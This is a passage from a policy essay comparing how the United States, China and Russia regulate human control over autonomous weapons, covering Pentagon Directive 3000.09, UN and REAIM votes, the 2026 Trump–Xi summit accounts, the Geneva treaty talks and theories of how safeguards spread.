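Of the three, only the United States has published detailed rules for its own forces. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. The directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, though journalists have often described it in those ways. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A captain who fires a missile into an area of sea that he knows contains only enemy warships may have used enough judgement, even if the missile then picks the ship.

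The directive is stricter about how a weapon reaches the troops:

1. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes to its software.
2. It must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or ask for new instructions.
3. Operators need training, and controls that show them clearly what the weapon is doing.
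4. Senior officials must approve it before formal development begins and again before any unit receives it.

Some weapons do not need the senior review. The main exemption covers automatic defences of crewed ships and bases, where a person supervises but attacks come too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The 2023 revision added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

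### A ban on almost nothing

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told United Nations talks in Geneva that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. They then listed five traits that define such a weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
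4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

A drone might circle over the front for two hours, look for enemy radars, and dive on the first one it finds without human approval. Its crew could recall it, it would attack only radars, and it would not learn in flight. It would have at most two of the five traits in China's definition, so that definition would not cover it. Under the Pentagon's directive, it would count as an autonomous weapon and need senior review. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would threaten his own troops. China could therefore support the ban while giving up almost nothing its military would want.

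In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. It also urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have all five traits it listed, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people keep control of them. Other governments can learn from these papers what China would accept in a treaty, but not who in the PLA would test a new weapon or who could refuse to field it.

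Russia opposes any new treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. Its diplomats accept that people should control weapons but argue that each state should decide how, and that direct control isn't the only way. In 2022 the Russian defence ministry published principles for weapons that use AI, which in general terms keep people responsible for them. Russia's insistence on discretion is fairly close to the American word "appropriate", except that the Pentagon attached a procedure to the word.

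### Signatures and votes

The United States tried to spread some of its practices through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration calls on states to test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. American diplomats weakened the text between the first version, in February 2023, and the final one that November. They dropped a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons and replaced "human judgment" with "appropriate care".

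The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called REAIM, on responsible AI in the military domain. About 60 governments endorsed the "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 endorsed a "blueprint" that included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told reporters at that summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, caught between restricting themselves and falling behind.

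The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has also voted each autumn on resolutions about autonomous weapons.

| Text or vote | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
| UN vote, 2023 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Proposed it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Absent |
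| UN vote, 2024 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| UN vote, 2025 | No | Abstained | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Absent |

Only the United States changed its vote at the UN, which provides a rough natural experiment on whether rivals follow the leader's example. If China had been following the United States, it should have moved towards "yes" while the Americans were voting "yes", or towards "no" after they switched, but it abstained every time. China also stopped endorsing the REAIM texts in 2024, when the United States was still signing them, so the American withdrawal in 2026 can't explain China's.

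China has its own reasons for abstaining, such as wanting to keep the subject in the Geneva talks, where any state can block a decision. A vote is also weak evidence of how a government handles its weapons, because a government can oppose a treaty and still test carefully. But America's example seems to have had hardly any effect, in either direction, on whether its rivals sign or how they vote.

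### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest joint promise by American and Chinese leaders on human control, though it covers only nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022.

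Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a much broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes what he told the television channel CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

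Bessent had described three promises of very different strength. The promise about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the one about "major military actions" would not. Under the promise about launching an operation, a general could order an attack on an island and let drones choose every target. The American campaign against Iran would easily meet this last standard because the president ordered it.

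In the Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), as copied by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, Xi urges both countries to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own advice and doesn't mention military decisions. The list of what the two sides agreed doesn't include AI.

The phrase wasn't new either, since Xi had used it at the White House in September, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at that meeting while Trump resisted curbs. That Xi used the phrase again is weak evidence of a new commitment.

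Xi may have agreed privately to something that his officials chose not to publish. More probably, Bessent described a general remark as an agreement. He doesn't run the armed forces, and he was answering questions about competition with China. In 2024 Beijing publicly agreed to a specific sentence on nuclear weapons, so the absence of a similar sentence in 2026 suggests that the two sides didn't negotiate one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could put an agreement in writing there.

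Russia had no part in the Lima or Shenzhen understandings. Vladimir Putin attended a summit with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that week. China's Foreign Ministry (2026) had announced it as the first face-to-face meeting of all three presidents. But Bessent credited the understanding on military AI to Trump and Xi alone.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

While the presidents met in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about whether to begin writing a treaty on autonomous weapons. They were reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

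A large majority of states wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 at the midpoint of the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish the rules within a year. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The Science Diplomat reported that Washington had proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) had already reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were pessimistic because of opposition from the United States and Russia.

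Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the week as the majority gave ground:

| When | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or possibly "consider and formulate", a protocol, or possibly an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
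| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and on the last night Russia refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his tone reflects that. But he gives a specific sequence of drafts, and the conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

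Blame is harder to divide between Russia and the United States. Løvold writes that both had gradually weakened the text. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes binding rules can stay quiet if another is certain to object, so Russia's stubbornness on the last night shows little about how far the United States would have gone if Russia had not objected.

The members will now work on the instrument for two years. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and that the members did not commit to binding rules. The decision goes only a little further than their 2023 decision, which told an expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument on these weapons. Russia, the United States and China can each still veto the result.

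The hardest argument will probably be about definitions. Thoni said the work should settle which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states may keep but regulate. China similarly divides weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. If the drafters adopted China's list of five traits for unacceptable weapons, they could announce a ban that every major power would sign and that would not require any army to give up anything.

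### What the Pentagon ordered in January

Pete Hegseth set out the current American approach on 9 January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. The memorandum, addressed to senior commanders and officials, does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human control over weapons.

Hegseth mainly stressed speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also warned that exercises without a meaningful role for AI might lose funding.

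He told officials to remove obstacles as if the country were at war. He listed testing and certification among the things that can become "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

Under the heading of "responsible AI", Hegseth rejected "utopian idealism". He barred models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He also gave officials 180 days to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. He did not mention testing, training or the ability to switch a system off, which the Political Declaration had made central to responsible use three years earlier.

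Much of what Hegseth attacked has nothing to do with control over weapons. Making an analyst wait a year for permission to install a program, or keeping a unit from getting another service's data, makes neither of them safer. The strategy also doesn't tell anyone to take people out of decisions. The danger comes more from what he ordered officials to measure, including how quickly units receive systems, how long operations take, how much people use the software, and what it contributes to missions. He didn't ask them to count accidents or track how often officers overrule the software.

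In an example with invented numbers, software proposes targets and 5 per cent of them are wrong. An officer who spends two minutes on each target and checks a second source catches 60 per cent of the errors, while one who spends 30 seconds on each catches 20 per cent.

| Time per target | Targets in eight hours | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 240 | 12 | about 5 |
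| 30 seconds | 960 | 48 | about 38 |

A person has approved every strike in both rows, and a report on operational speed would show a fourfold improvement, but the second officer approves about eight times as many wrong targets. Both officers are "in the loop," so a government could greatly shorten the review without breaking any promise that Bessent described.

### Does the directive still stand?

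Hegseth did not repeal Directive 3000.09 in his strategy, but he told the Pentagon's chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, which makes a quiet repeal difficult.

A contract dispute in February 2026 is better evidence that the directive was still in force seven weeks after the strategy. The AI company Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" without exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon moved to stop using its products. Officials said they planned no such uses but would not let a supplier limit lawful ones. OpenAI then signed a contract, and the parts it published cite the 2023 edition of the directive and its testing requirements. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian also reported in November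 that the Pentagon had its own working group on autonomous weapons, which may be the one that the 2023 revision created.

The directive matters more now that contracts allow "any lawful use". The American government doesn't think the laws of war require a person to approve each attack. If suppliers can't impose that requirement either, the Pentagon's own policy is the main thing that keeps a person's judgement in the process. That policy is intact, but it's easier to get round than it was in 2025 because the Barrier Removal Board can waive it. The directive's senior reviews and tests aren't statutory, so on a plain reading the board could set them aside for a weapon that a commander wants quickly, although the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary. Nothing public shows that this has happened, and officials might reasonably read the board's powers more narrowly.

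### The example abroad

The United States now gives its rivals conflicting evidence about its intentions. A PLA analyst can read both Bessent's promise that people will always be involved and Hegseth's instruction to accept the risks of imperfect alignment. He would be sensible to give more weight to Hegseth, because Hegseth was giving orders to his own officers and Bessent was describing a diplomatic success on television. American analysts apply the same rule when they trust Chinese technical journals over Chinese diplomats. As the example of Northland and Southland showed, a country that expects its rival to automate has less reason for restraint. A published order to move faster strengthens that expectation, even if no American weapon has changed.

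Beijing also gains an easy diplomatic advantage, because Xi can call for AI "under human control" while the United States votes with Russia. Washington could try to embarrass Beijing by demanding the PLA's testing rules, but that demand was stronger when American officials were proud of their own rules.

### What crews and engineers do

Engineering and training determine whether human control works in practice, but the least information is available about them. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size. The staff cut and a monthly board that treats testing as a possible obstacle are reasons to expect less testing. Testing and training are meant to find failures like those reported before the Minab school strike.

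PLA Daily has called for training that teaches officers to overrule bad advice from software, but China has not published how many units train this way or any standard for testing autonomous weapons.

In Russia, the pressure to reduce human control has come from jamming. Besides the Lancet, Russian forces have used a small attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. A claim from Russia's enemy calls for some caution, but the Ukrainians had wreckage to examine. Activists quoted by ABC News think drones that strike independently have appeared in only a few places so far.

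| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | A clear promise on nuclear weapons in 2024, a vaguer one on all military AI in 2026 | The same promise in 2024, only a general phrase in 2026 | No part in either understanding |
| Votes and treaties | Moved from support to opposition | Stopped endorsing REAIM texts, abstains at the UN | Steady opposition |
| National directives | Detailed, in force in early 2026, easier to waive | None public | General principles only |
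| Engineering and training | Faster fielding, fewer testers | Some training in doubting software, extent unknown | More autonomy at the front under jamming |

On this evidence, the term "human control" has spread widely, but the procedures for enforcing it have not visibly spread from the United States to either rival, and they have become weaker in the United States.

### Three explanations

Some analysts think rivals mostly copy each other's capabilities, not the controls on them. Engineers can take apart a captured drone to see how it works, and a force that copies a good antenna loses fewer drones the same month. When a Pentagon committee rejects a dangerous design, rivals have no hardware to study and can't see the accident it prevented. The difference in speed is the best evidence for this view. Russia soon copied Ukraine's drone branch, and the United States copied the Shahed within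 a few years, but Directive 3000.09 has been public since 2012, and neither China nor Russia has published anything like it.

But foreign analysts, like foreign armies, have trouble seeing safeguards. If the PLA had a secret directive with two reviews and strict tests, the public record would look the same as it does now. The comparison therefore overstates the gap by an unknown amount.

Jinghan Zeng's work on Chinese writing suggests that rivals can also copy a leading power's safeguards. He found that Chinese specialists use the United States as their yardstick, so they may measure their caution as well as their weapons against the American standard. Washington would then influence Beijing both by restraining itself and by abandoning that restraint. The coded nuclear locks are a precedent. The closest recent case is the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, which Western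 governments made in 2022 and China joined in 2024. However, China joined through direct talks between two presidents, two months after it declined to endorse similar words in Seoul, so this looks more like a bargain than imitation. The UN votes are evidence against Zeng's argument at the diplomatic level. The 2012 directive is evidence against it at the level of national rules, though weaker because of the secrecy problem.

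Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss look at what armed forces do rather than what they copy. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they argued that standards of acceptable conduct also grow out of practice. When many forces use a weapon in a certain way and nobody objects strongly, that use becomes normal, and diplomats later write rules that fit it. The standard of human control can therefore fall without any government deciding to lower it.

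Air defence is their best example. Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems in 2021 and concluded that decades of automation had left many operators supervising machines that they couldn't properly question. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. The software had misclassified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Yet the Pentagon's rules followed existing practice. It exempted supervised defences of this type from senior review in 2012, after governments had accepted them for years, and added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023, as armed forces bought more of them.

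This explanation also has weak points. Changes in practice can return control to people, as the use of fibre-optic drones did in Ukraine. It's also unclear that the old standard was higher, since gunners in the Second World War fired on their own aircraft without any software involved.

All three explanations predict more autonomy in 2026, so the general trend can't separate them. Other evidence could:

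- **Forces under the same pressure that don't admire each other's rules.** Russia and Ukraine have both added target recognition to drones that jamming would otherwise defeat, although Ukraine's allies favour stricter control than Russia does. This supports Bode and Huelss, since the shared conditions seem to matter more than whose policy each country prefers.
- **An American change of course.** If Chinese rules tightened after American ones did, or loosened after 2026, Zeng would have a strong case. The timing would have to be close, and the PLA would have to adopt something peculiar to the Americans, such as two separate senior reviews. An off switch would prove nothing, because any careful engineer wants one.
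- **What buyers ask for.** The PLA's published requests for AI could show whether it wants software that waits for an officer's confirmation, records who approved a target, or lets a crew abort an attack. If such features were common, rivals would be adopting safeguards without announcing them, and the view that they copy only capabilities would be wrong.
- **What forces change after an accident.** Kuang Lasheng's warning about outdated information, a month or two after Minab, shows that Chinese officers study American failures. It would be a sign of a spreading safeguard if the PLA then required a second check on old targets before a strike.

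The requests that Probasco and her colleagues collected are probably the best place to start because, unlike a president's promise or a diplomat's vote, each one describes a machine that somebody in the PLA wanted to use.
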